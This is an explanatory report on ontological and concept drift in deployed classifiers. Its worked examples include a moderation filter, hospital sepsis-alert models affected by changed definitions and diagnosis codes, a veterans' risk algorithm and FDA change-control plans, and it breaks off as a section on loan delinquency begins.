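# Ontological drift in deployed AI systems: when the meaning of a category changes after training

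## What it means for a category to drift

Ontological drift occurs when a category changes in what it covers, how people define it or how they record it, while an AI system goes on using the earlier version. Most of the systems at issue are classifiers, programs that take an input, such as a patient's chart, a loan record or a message, and return a category, such as "sepsis", "delinquent" or "abusive". Developers train a classifier on past examples that a person or a procedure has labeled with an answer, adjusting the program until its answers match the labels as often as possible. The program may then stay the same for months or years. If the meaning of "abusive" narrows during that time, the program keeps sorting by the old meaning, and its output may look no different from before.

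This report uses "ontology" in its information-science sense, meaning an inventory of the kinds of thing that a system distinguishes, with their definitions. The terminology for ontological drift has not settled. Some people in banking write about "ontology drift", and in the theory of agents that revise their own picture of the world, a related problem is called "model splintering". The machine-learning literature is mostly about "concept drift", a statistical notion that partly overlaps with ontological drift.

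### Extension, rule and code

A category's extension is the set of things that fall under it, and it changes when new kinds of thing appear. The labelling rule is the definition, policy or procedure people use to assign labels, and someone can rewrite it. The recording code is the symbol or field that stands for the category in the data, such as a diagnosis code, and it can change even if the category's members and definition stay the same.

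This division is close to one from research on the Semantic Web, the effort to give web data machine-readable vocabularies. *Concept drift and how to identify it* (Wang, Schlobach and Klein, 2011) divides the meaning of a concept into its intension (the properties that define it), its extension (the things it covers) and its label (its name). In machine learning, a label is instead the answer on an example. The paper's running example is the European Union. Its extension changed when its membership went from 25 countries to 27 between 2006 and 2007. Its label had changed earlier, from European Community to European Union. Its intension changed as its defining properties moved from a set of economic treaties to a political, military and social organisation.

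*Release Early, Release Often* (Meroño-Peñuela, Guéret and Schlobach, 2015) gives a formal version, in which the meaning of a concept C is a triple made up of its name, written label(C), the set of its properties, int(C), and the set of things it covers, ext(C). For each part, a similarity function compares two dated versions of the concept on a scale from 0 to 1, and any value below 1 counts as a change.

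The name in this triple corresponds to the recording code, and the intension corresponds more loosely to the labelling rule, since a moderation team can raise the threshold in its guidelines without anyone thinking the nature of abuse has changed. A rule can also shift without being edited. Wittek, Darányi and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring Term Drift Based on Semantic Consistency in an Evolving Vector Field*, count it as semantic drift when different communities of users reinterpret the same concept. Names rarely change without some change in meaning. Shi, Janowicz and colleagues (2025), in *What, When, and Where Do You Mean?*, cite "global warming", a research keyword that lost ground to "climate change" partly because the newer term covers a wider range of effects. Replacing "global warming" with "climate change" in an archive would therefore misdescribe some older papers.

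Read strictly, the formal definition of drift sets the bar for changes in extension far too low. A reviewer of the manuscript *Predicting Concept Drift in Linked Data* objected that adding or removing one instance would count, even in a class that may hold a huge number of them. Fokkens, ter Braake and colleagues go further in *On the Semantics of Concept Drift* and reserve the term for changes of intension. They point out that the extension of "pig" changes with every birth and slaughter, while the concept stays the same. A new government changes what "government" refers to, which is worth recording, but it doesn't change the concept either. A change in the European Union's membership does change the concept, because the member states are part of what defines it.

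Their restriction is too tight for a deployed classifier, where the workable threshold for drift is a new kind of member. The pig example is right, since a pig detector doesn't need retraining when more pigs are born. But it may need retraining when a new breed looks like nothing in the training photographs, even if the dictionary definition of "pig" hasn't changed.

It can also be unclear whether a category is still the same one after enough change. Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues, following Wang and colleagues, split the intension into a rigid part and a non-rigid part and count two versions as one concept only if the rigid parts agree. Fokkens and colleagues likewise speak of "conceptual replacement" when a concept loses its core. In their example, the core of democracy is "voting power for people", which has stayed stable while the franchise has widened from men with a certain income to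 nearly all adults. Wang and colleagues left the question open and built two versions of their framework, one for concepts that persist through change and one for concepts that exist only at a moment and turn into similar successors. In deployment, the question matters less than it seems to, because the output column keeps its name either way and the people who read it take the name in its current meaning.

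Fokkens and colleagues also draw a more practical distinction between revising a definition because it was wrong and revising it because the world changed. In the first case, labels made under the old definition were wrong from the start, but in the second they remain a correct record of their time.

### The statistical vocabulary

Write X for the input and Y for the right label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives how often each combination of the two occurs, and it factors:

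P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) is the distribution of inputs the system receives. P(Y|X), which a classifier tries to learn, is the probability of each label given the input. In the broadest usage, drift is any change in the joint distribution P(X,Y) between two dates.

A covariate shift occurs when P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on images from sunny days. Rain and snow make the images unfamiliar but don't change what counts as a car. Concept drift occurs when P(Y|X) changes, so that the same input now calls for a different answer, or for the same answers in different proportions.

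The frequency of labels, P(Y), can also change. The standard pure case is label shift, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines as a change in P(Y) with P(X|Y) constant. For example, there may be more cases of influenza this month, with the same symptoms as usual. Surveys tend to list label shift separately from concept drift, but the two can occur together. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X), so when influenza becomes more common, P(Y|X), the probability that a given feverish patient has it, normally rises as well, even though the meaning of "influenza" has not changed.

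Terminology for drift is inconsistent across the literature. Many authors call a change in P(Y|X) "real drift" and a change in P(X) "virtual drift". *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists seven names for a change in P(Y|X), including "concept shift", "conditional shift" and "population drift". According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), some authors use "concept shift" for any abrupt change and "concept drift" only for continuous ones. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines real drift in terms of P(X|Y) rather than P(Y|X).

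Ontological drift usually shows up as concept drift. When a labelling rule is rewritten, some of the same messages receive a different Y, so P(Y|X) changes. The effect of changing a recording code depends on whether the code is used to build the labels or as an input. If a hospital builds its labels by searching for a diagnosis code and that code is retired, new patients with the condition are recorded as negatives, and the recorded P(Y|X) drops even though the patients are no different. If the code is an input instead, the old code disappears from X and an unfamiliar one appears, so the first visible change is in P(X).

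A new kind of thing can cause either virtual drift or concept drift. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) describes "expansionary" virtual drift, in which inputs come from a region the model has never seen. The right answers for familiar inputs stay the same in its pure form, but some of them change in its mixed form. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) also classifies examples from unknown classes as virtual drift. This classification assumes that the inputs contain enough detail to distinguish the new thing from familiar ones. If the new thing produces the same measurements as an old thing but belongs in a different category, the same input now has a different mix of right answers, which is concept drift.

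### A filter whose inputs never move

A category can drift with little visible change from outside. Suppose a filter receives 10,000 messages and flags the 2,000 that contain a certain feature. The moderation team then adopts a narrower definition of a violation, and people relabel the same messages.

| | Violations among the 2,000 flagged | Violations among the other 8,000 | Precision | Accuracy |
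|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 1,800 | 160 | 90% | 96.4% |
| Narrower rule | 1,000 | 80 | 50% | 89.2% |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are violations. Accuracy is the share of all messages that the filter classifies correctly. Under the old rule, it correctly flags 1,800 violations and leaves 7,840 harmless messages alone, so its accuracy is 9,640 in 10,000. Under the narrower rule, those counts are 1,000 and 7,920, so accuracy falls to 8,920 in 10,000.

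An accuracy of 89.2% is no better than flagging nothing. The narrower rule leaves only 1,080 violations among the 10,000 items, so a filter that never flagged anything would also be right 8,920 times. Under the old rule, that same filter would have scored 80.4%.

P(X) does not change in this example. The feature occurs in 20% of messages before and after the rewrite, so a dashboard that tracks inputs or the flag rate shows a flat line. In general, monitoring inputs alone can miss concept drift. P(Y|X) does change, falling from 90% to 50% for messages with the feature and from 2% to 1% for messages without it. A team that keeps testing the filter on labels from before the rewrite will still measure 96.4% accuracy. That figure is calculated correctly, but it measures agreement with a rule that no longer applies.

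Two other common scores, AUC and calibration, respond very differently. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Counting ties as half, the filter's AUC falls only from about 0.95 to about 0.91, because flagged messages are still much more likely to be violations than unflagged ones. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If the filter gives each flagged message a 90% probability of being a violation, that probability was exactly right under the old rule and is now 40 percentage points too high. A changed category can leave a model's ranking nearly intact while making its probabilities badly wrong, so AUC alone may not reveal the problem.

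### Concept drift without a changed category

Early research on drift also covered the converse case, in which P(Y|X) changes but the category does not. Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, described algorithms that learn from a moving window of recent examples and store old concept descriptions in case an earlier situation returns. They cited Schlimmer and Granger (1986) for the term "concept drift" and introduced the term "hidden context" for a circumstance that affects the right answer but is not among the inputs. In one of their examples, a program learned to spread work across a cluster of computers. It had access only to the lengths of various queues, but whether a machine was overloaded depended on the mix of jobs it was running.

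Widmer and Kubat also gave two kinds of weather example. "Mild weather" means one thing in Siberia and another in Central Africa, so the hidden context changes the category. Rules for predicting the weather also vary with the season, but there the category is fixed and only the signs that predict it change. What counts as rain, for instance, is the same in every month. The difference hardly matters for an algorithm that only has to keep its error rate down, and machine-learning researchers have mostly left it unexamined.

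Barboza and colleagues divide drift more finely, by cause. They start from a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and outside noise, written X_i := f_i(pa_i, U_i), where pa_i stands for the direct causes, or "parents", of X_i and U_i for the noise. Drift is a change in some part of this model. In exogenous drift, the distribution of the noise changes. In endogenous drift, one of the functions f_i changes, so that one variable affects another differently; if that function determines the target Y, they call it target drift. Confounder drift is a change in a variable that influences both an input and the target, and structural drift adds or removes a causal link. They match exogenous drift to a change in P(X) and all the others to a change in P(Y|X).

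Two of their medical examples are concept drift with a fixed category. In one, a patient who takes a drug for a long time may develop resistance, so the same dose has less effect, but the definition of "effect" stays the same. In the other, sicker patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the share of severe cases rises, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes, even though the treatment has the same effect as before on patients of any given severity.

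The analysis also shows that whether something counts as concept drift can depend on which variables the developer chose as inputs. When a mechanism upstream of the target changes, the probability of Y given all its direct causes stays the same, but the probability of Y given a remoter cause may change. A model that uses the remoter cause may therefore have to adapt when one that uses all the direct causes does not. In the simulated data, the predictions of a simple classifier refitted on successive windows of 200 samples diverged from those of a classifier fitted at the start, even under exogenous drift, where every causal relation was intact. An estimate of P(Y|X) can evidently change when only the inputs have changed, so apparent concept drift should be interpreted with some caution.

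Rewriting a labelling rule changes the function that produces Y, so it is target drift. Barboza and colleagues derive the corollary that when Y has no effects among the inputs, target drift changes P(Y|X) but not P(X). The message filter fits this case. But drug resistance also changes the function that produces Y. Although the causal classification is more detailed, it puts a change in the body and a change in the labelling rule in the same class, and no statistic computed from X and Y can distinguish them.

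A current annotator can relabel cases from before the change to show whether the category or the world has changed. If the old cases keep their labels, the change was in the world. For example, a patient who recovered last year still counts as recovered. But of the 1,960 messages that broke the old moderation rule, 880 would now pass, so that category has changed.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

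Drifts also differ in pace. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a drift's width as the distance between its start and its end. A sudden (or abrupt) drift has width zero. In a gradual drift, the old and new concepts coexist while the new one accounts for a growing share of the data. Many authors distinguish this from incremental drift, in which a single concept changes continuously from one state to another. This distinction is hard to maintain. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives card fraud as an example of incremental drift. As customers receive cards with a new type of chip, new types of fraud spread until everyone has the new card. But this would also fit the definition of gradual drift, because old and new cards coexist while the proportion of new ones grows.

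Labels may well change gradually after a new labelling rule takes effect, if annotators take weeks to learn it or different offices adopt it at different times. The rule's effective date can make this look like a textbook case of sudden drift.

Recurring drift is the return of an earlier concept, and Widmer and Kubat's algorithms stored old descriptions to handle it. Researchers disagree about whether a regular return counts as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* limits the term to unforeseeable change, and under that definition hotter summers and cooler winters are part of the concept. This is reasonable if the model has the date among its inputs. Without the date, the season is a hidden context, and the model's errors will recur every year.

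A learner can track a changing concept only if the concept changes slowly enough. Widmer and Kubat cite theoretical work by Helmbold and Long, who start from the observation that tracking is impossible if concepts may change without restriction. If the correct rule flips at random between "always yes" and "always no" after every example, past data don't help predict the next case.

Large language models are at the other extreme, since many of them learn from a fixed body of text and then stop. The training cutoff is the date when a model's training data ends, and changes after that date are missing from the model, whether they were sudden or slow. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model trained before 2023, which may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami when asked what team Lionel Messi plays for. That answer is out of date, but the meaning of "football club" has not changed.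 It is harder to notice when a word's definition has changed since the cutoff, because the model's answer can be fluent, consistent and correct by the old definition.

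## Sepsis alerts and changing diagnosis codes

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Delayed treatment raises the risk of death, but the early signs resemble those of many other illnesses, so hospitals use software to monitor every patient for it. The software calculates a risk score from the vital signs, laboratory results, drug orders and past diagnoses in the electronic health record. When the score passes a threshold, the software alerts a nurse or doctor, who examines the patient.

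The Epic Sepsis Model, from the US health-record company Epic Systems, is perhaps the most widely used program of this kind. Epic released the first version in 2018 and a rebuilt one in 2022, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Both versions score each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

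### The working definitions of sepsis

Doctors have no single test for sepsis and often can't be sure a patient had it until afterwards. Anyone who trains or evaluates a sepsis alert therefore needs a rule that a computer can use to label old records. At least four such rules are in use.

The simplest rule counts a patient as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis with a diagnosis code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). But billing practices differ between hospitals, and a discharge code doesn't record when the illness began.

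SEP-1, the rule behind Medicare's reporting of hospital quality in the United States, requires at least two signs of body-wide inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse, and a failing organ. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed the Adult Sepsis Event to count cases across the population. This rule requires a culture (a sample sent to the laboratory to look for microbes), sustained antibiotic treatment and a failing organ. Most researchers use Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition from 2016. It says a patient has sepsis if doctors suspect an infection and the patient's SOFA score, which grades the function of six organ systems, rises by at least 2 points.

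Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how much the choice of definition matters. They trained the second Epic model locally on Sepsis-3 labels, ran it silently on 198,494 hospital encounters in the Mass General Brigham system between March and August 2024, and scored the same predictions against three definitions.

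| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Median time from arrival to recorded onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 4.1 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 5.8 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 1.7 hours |

The model and the patients are the same in every row, yet about two and a half times as many encounters meet Sepsis-3 as meet SEP-1. The AUC is highest for SEP-1, a definition the model wasn't trained on, but at a threshold of 9 the model's alerts are less precise under SEP-1 than under Sepsis-3. The model flagged about 42,000 encounters at that threshold, and 11.4% of them met Sepsis-3. Only 2,366 encounters in the whole study met SEP-1, so even if the model had flagged all of them, its precision under SEP-1 could not have exceeded about 5.6%.

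Studies published in 2026 still use Sepsis-3, but the SOFA score it relies on has been revised. Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) published the new version, SOFA-2, in October 2025 because the drugs and devices that support failing organs had changed considerably since the original score appeared in 1996. SOFA-2 alters all six components. According to *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, the largest changes are to the lung and kidney components, which now, for example, account for non-invasive ventilation and adjust urine output for body weight.

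A hospital that adopts SOFA-2 can therefore keep the criterion "a rise of at least 2 points" and still change who counts as septic. The size of this effect is uncertain. *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis* reports that 11% of patients score higher than before, while others score lower. *An exploratory study evaluating the predictive capacity of the CALLY index* cites findings that the two versions produce comparable score distributions in patients with sepsis. Both can be true, because increases in some patients' scores and decreases in others' can leave the overall distribution much the same.

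Dutta and colleagues note that a revised Adult Sepsis Event is also under consideration. *Clinical Criteria for the Definition of Refractory Septic Shock* (Leone, Myatra and colleagues, 2026) sets out consensus criteria for the most severe form of the disease but does not change the definition of sepsis itself.

### Michigan's 0.63

In the best-known criticism of the Epic sepsis model, Karandeep Singh and his colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the first version on close to 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. They measured an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported one between 0.76 and 0.83. In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap to a difference in definition, although the study is often taken as evidence that the model decayed.

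Epic had taken its sepsis cases from billing records and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a rule closer to those of Medicare and the CDC, and removed scores from patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician had acted. Singh told Malcom that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to a hospital or a patient.

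The timing matters because the first version used antibiotics as an input, so a score that rises after a doctor prescribes them partly reflects the doctor's suspicion of infection. Dutta and colleagues cite an evaluation by Kamran and colleagues in which the same version's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the evaluators kept only predictions from before treatment.

The drop in AUC from 0.83 to 0.63 reflects a mismatch between two labelling rules, and it would have appeared on the day Epic released the model. Differences between hospitals may also explain part of it. When Wong, Currey and colleagues scored the first version of the model at four health systems using one definition, Sepsis-3, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

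### What a change of codes did to a rebuilt model

Measuring drift requires keeping the model and the labelling rule fixed while the date of the data changes. Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) did this in *AI Gone Astray*, a technical supplement to an investigation by the health news outlet STAT. They couldn't obtain Epic's and Dascena's commercial sepsis models, so they built their own from the companies' published lists of inputs. Their results describe these reconstructions, not the commercial products. The study also leaves out any retraining that a hospital might have done.

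The data came from about 50,000 intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. The models predicted Sepsis-3 onset six hours ahead from up to 24 hours of records. The Dascena-style models used age and six vital signs. The Epic-style models used more than 40 inputs, including laboratory results, medication and diagnosis codes for nine chronic conditions such as diabetes and heart failure. For each set of inputs, the researchers trained a logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight, and a recurrent neural network, which reads the hourly measurements in sequence. They trained the models on patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on unseen patients from that period and three later periods. Each AUC is the average of three runs.

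| Model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic-style network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic-style network, no diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic-style regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic-style regression, no diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Dascena-style network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
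| Dascena-style regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The Epic-style network ended the decade barely better than guessing, and most of its decline came in the period when the hospital changed its diagnosis codes. In October 2015, Beth Israel switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10, which uses different codes for the same diseases. After the switch, the record of a patient with diabetes contained a code that was absent from the training data in place of the one the network had learned. The switch changed how the network's inputs were recorded without changing what "diabetes" or "sepsis" means.

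To test this explanation, the researchers removed the diagnosis codes and trained the models again. The network's AUC in the last period rose from 0.525 to 0.671, and its drop in AUC over the decade shrank from 0.204 to 0.045. When the researchers mixed patients from all years in training and testing, the codes barely improved the network's AUC, which was 0.787 with them and 0.783 without them.

The regression, however, lost 0.080 with the codes and 0.082 without them, so the switch explains none of its decline. A likely reason is that a missing code removes only one term from a regression's sum, whereas the network passed the codes through several layers, which could distort every later calculation. The experiment doesn't confirm this explanation, but it does show that the damage from a changed code depends on how the model uses it, and that a hospital can't infer the size of the problem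 from the size of the coding change.

### An onset that moved

Even without diagnosis codes, both Epic-style models declined in the last period. Yang, Karstens and colleagues found a second change, in the label. Their version of Sepsis-3 dates onset from the suspicion of infection, which they infer from a pair of orders, one for antibiotics and one for a microbiological sample. The label therefore depends on when clinicians send samples.

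Over the decade, clinicians at Beth Israel took fewer samples in the first 10 hours of an intensive care stay, with the drop concentrated between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Between the first and last periods, swabs fell by 57%, sputum samples by 39% and blood cultures by 16%, while urine samples rose by 6%. Antibiotic use did not change much. The average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission.

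If a nurse sends a culture three hours later than colleagues used to, the recorded onset of sepsis can move by three hours even though the infection is the same. The window of data that the model receives moves with it. If nobody sends a culture, the rule records no sepsis, however ill the patient is. The text of the labelling rule stayed the same, but the events it labelled as sepsis changed, which makes this a closer example of ontological drift than the ICD switch.

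It is unknown how much of the remaining decline this caused, because the researchers plotted the two trends without testing their effect on the AUC. Clinicians they interviewed suggested that mergers and new partnerships had changed the hospital's patient population and, with it, testing habits. A different population might also develop sepsis later in the hospital stay, in which case part of the shift from 9 to 12 hours would be a real delay in onset.

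### The alerts of spring 2020

In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. The first COVID-19 patients had arrived three to four weeks earlier. The episode has become a standard example of outside events disrupting a clinical model. It may look like a change in the meaning of sepsis, since hospitals were filling with patients whose organs were failing from an infection the developers had never seen.

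In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts across four health systems, including Michigan's. They compared the week beginning 21 days before each system's first COVID-19 case with the week beginning 21 days after. Daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert therefore rose from 9% to 21%.

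A changed mix of patients explains part of this. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of the healthiest patients were gone. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced the original 953 alerts, a share of 14.4%. The loss of these patients can therefore explain at most 5 points of the 11-point increase. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new or sicker patients, or from a change in how the model scored similar patients.

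New and sicker patients are a plausible source of the alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed transfer to intensive care or died. A model that gives such patients high scores may be working as it did in 2019. That would be covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for a given input stays the same.

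The counts don't show whether the answers stayed the same, because the study didn't measure accuracy. Someone would have to review the flagged patients' charts and decide which of them had sepsis. Even correct alerts could have been a nuisance because, as Wong, Cao and colleagues point out, many hospitals had built their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection. Sepsis also includes organ failure from a viral infection, so an alert for a COVID-19 patient could be correct and still send a nurse to a checklist designed for bacterial infection. The pause at Michigan is good evidence that the alerts had become a burden, but it gives little reason to think the category had drifted.

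### Code-based and laboratory-based labels

If changing codes and habits disturb labels, models whose labels come from diagnosis codes should drift more than models whose labels come from laboratory values. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) offer a rough comparison in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*. They studied about 371,000 cases from a community hospital and a specialised heart and diabetes centre in Germany, and trained separate models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury. The labels for sepsis and delirium came from ICD codes at discharge, while those for kidney injury came from standard diagnostic criteria based on laboratory values. They trained the models on earlier years and tested them on 2018–2021 at the first hospital and 2019–2021 at the second.

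No model's AUC changed significantly. For sepsis, it stayed near 0.96 at the community hospital and 0.98 at the specialised one. These figures are high partly because the models scored patients at the end of their stay, when their records were most complete. Calibration, however, did change. At the community hospital, the predicted and observed risks of sepsis and delirium diverged at higher probabilities, and at the specialised hospital, calibration shifted slightly for sepsis. Calibration for kidney injury did not shift at either hospital.

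Kidney injury was also far more common, so sample size might have explained its steadier curve. To test this, the researchers shrank the kidney data and, separately, lowered the rate of cases, but no shift appeared. They suggest that changes in coding policy affect discharge codes more than laboratory criteria. This remains a hypothesis because three conditions are too few to separate the effect of the label type from that of the disease, and the researchers did not check whether coding policy changed at the time of the shift.

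Their data preparation gives a more direct sign that the label drifted. The specialised hospital recorded much less delirium in the early years, and the rise coincided with a campaign to recognise and treat it better. The researchers discarded the hospital's records from before 2017 because they suspected that many earlier cases of delirium had not been labelled.

Neither hospital had a surge of alerts during COVID-19. At the community hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis was almost the same in both years. The rise began before the pandemic, and the researchers link it to longer patient records, which gave the model more observations that could trigger an alert. Calibration shifted measurably, but the researchers found no significant loss in the models' usefulness for decisions at the thresholds that mattered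 to clinicians.

Calibration can also worsen when no definition changes. In *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026) examined 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive care units in southern Poland from 2010 to 2020, using a registry that never changed its variable definitions. The outcome was death in the unit, which leaves little room for reinterpretation. The association with death still varied over time for 22 of 48 patient characteristics, though for only 6 of those after adjustment for the participating hospitals and the mix of patients. A fixed model still ranked patients well but predicted too many deaths in the final period. A calibration shift in a sepsis model therefore doesn't by itself prove that the label changed.

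### When fewer people go to hospital

The US Veterans Health Administration uses its Care Assessment Needs algorithm to estimate each patient's chance of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent study of drift in a deployed medical algorithm. The researchers used the original weights to recalculate the algorithm's scores for 7.2 million veterans, with 27.8 million yearly observations. They compared scores from 2016 to 2020 with outcomes measured the following March.

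The algorithm ranks veterans, and several offices treat the top tenth as high-risk. The precision of that flag fell from 18.3% to 14.3% over the study period, which corresponds to 18,288 more false positives. The researchers found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores. Precision then dropped to 15.7% for the 2019 scores and 14.3% for the 2020 scores. The drop from 2019 to 2020, which the researchers used to isolate the start of the pandemic, accounts for only 1.4 of the 4 percentage points.

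Nineteen inputs had shifted, including office visits, telehealth use, hospital stays and several laboratory and vital-sign measurements. Diagnoses and prescriptions had hardly changed. Kolla and colleagues retrained the algorithm on 2016 data without the shifted inputs, but this did not reduce the drift.

A better explanation is that the outcome became less common. The share of veterans who died or entered hospital within 90 days dropped from 3.76% to 2.97%. At the start, the flag caught 48.4% of these veterans and wrongly included 8.5% of the rest. If those two rates had stayed the same, the drop in the outcome alone would have cut precision to about 14.9%, most of the way to the observed figure. A flag that always covers a tenth of the population must include more false positives when fewer people have the outcome.

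The definition of the outcome, "hospitalised or dead within 90 days", was the same in 2016 and 2021, but what a hospitalisation indicated about a patient may well have changed. If some veterans who would once have been admitted stayed at home and saw a doctor by video, the outcome covered a smaller share of the seriously ill. The fall in precision would then overstate how much worse the algorithm had become at finding seriously ill patients. The study has no independent measure of illness to test this. The question affects more than the algorithm's score, because the Veterans Health Administration tracks what share of the high-risk group receives palliative care.

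### Missing and late inputs

Most of these studies reconstruct drift from old records. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. One system predicted sepsis in the emergency department and on the wards, making 410,000 predictions for about 26,000 patients.

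The sepsis model's AUC was 0.80 at validation, 0.79 in the first six months of use and 0.75 afterwards. Its calibration slope fell sooner and further, from 0.99 to 0.86 and then 0.69. A slope of 1 means that predicted risks are spread as widely as the real ones, while a slope of 0.69 means that high risks are overestimated and low risks underestimated. Staff who monitored only the AUC would have seen almost no change in the first six months.

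Kopanitsa then compared the monthly slope with possible causes, expressing each effect per standard deviation of the indicator so that the effects were comparable. Missing inputs had the strongest association with a falling slope (−0.38), followed by changes in which inputs were available (−0.34) and late data (−0.27). The frequency of sepsis had a weaker association (−0.16), and patient demographics had almost none (−0.04). The missing inputs were mainly recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and forms that staff had not yet completed.

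These associations come from at most two years of monthly figures, and Kopanitsa doesn't present them as causal. They suggest that the trouble lay in how, and how quickly, the hospital recorded patient data. The label may or may not have drifted too. It was a clinician's diagnosis of sepsis, and the study didn't check whether clinicians applied the same standard at the end as at the start. Such a check would also be slow because sepsis labels took 3 to 14 days to arrive, whereas a missing laboratory value is visible at the moment of prediction.

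### Updating a regulated device

For the second version of its sepsis model, Epic changed the type of model, and each hospital now tunes it on local records before use. At the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, its AUC on Sepsis-3 was between 0.82 and 0.92, higher at every site than the first version's. The same score still means different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37.

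Where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a program as a medical device, the manufacturer may need to submit a new application before making such changes. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for changes in advance. The FDA introduced the idea in a 2019 white paper, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024). The agency issued guidance in December 2024 and the current final version on 18 August 2025, as the National Law Review reports.

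In a plan under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer describes the modifications it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan alongside the device's marketing application. If it accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. The guidance covers the three main routes to market: 510(k) clearance for devices similar to an existing one, De Novo classification for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for those with the highest risk. It also describes when a modification still requires a new submission, as Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

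A change in diagnosis codes looks well suited to such a plan. A manufacturer can foresee that hospitals will adopt a new edition of the ICD, commit to retraining on the new codes, and specify the AUC and calibration that the updated model must reach. A change in the definition of sepsis is harder to plan for, because validation needs labels that depend on that definition. A manufacturer that wrote its plan in 2024 around the original SOFA score would have committed to testing every update against a rule that critical-care specialists revised a year later. Each update could pass that test while the model moved further from what clinicians had come to mean by sepsis.

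## Loan delinquency during payment relief

A loan is delinquent when the borrower has fallen behind on payments, and seriously delinquent when the borrower is 90 days behind. In the United States, lenders regularly report the status of each account to credit bureaus, companies that keep files on about 90% of adults. Lenders use credit scores calculated from these files to decide whom to lend to and at what rate.

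Developers train a credit score on borrowers' files as they stood on some past date. The inputs include payment history, balances, the number and age of the loans, and card utilisation, the share of a credit card limit in use. The labels come from what the same borrowers did next. *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak* (Kowalik, Liu and Wang, 2021) explains that the Equifax Risk Score predicts whether a borrower will become 90 or more days late within 24 months. Its developers must therefore wait two years for a complete set of labels. The label for a borrower scored in March 2019 depends on records up to March 2021, so even a model with only pre-pandemic inputs can have a year of pandemic records in its labels.

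In such a model, future delinquency is the label, and past delinquency is among the most important inputs. A change in how lenders record delinquency therefore affects both.

### Current without paying

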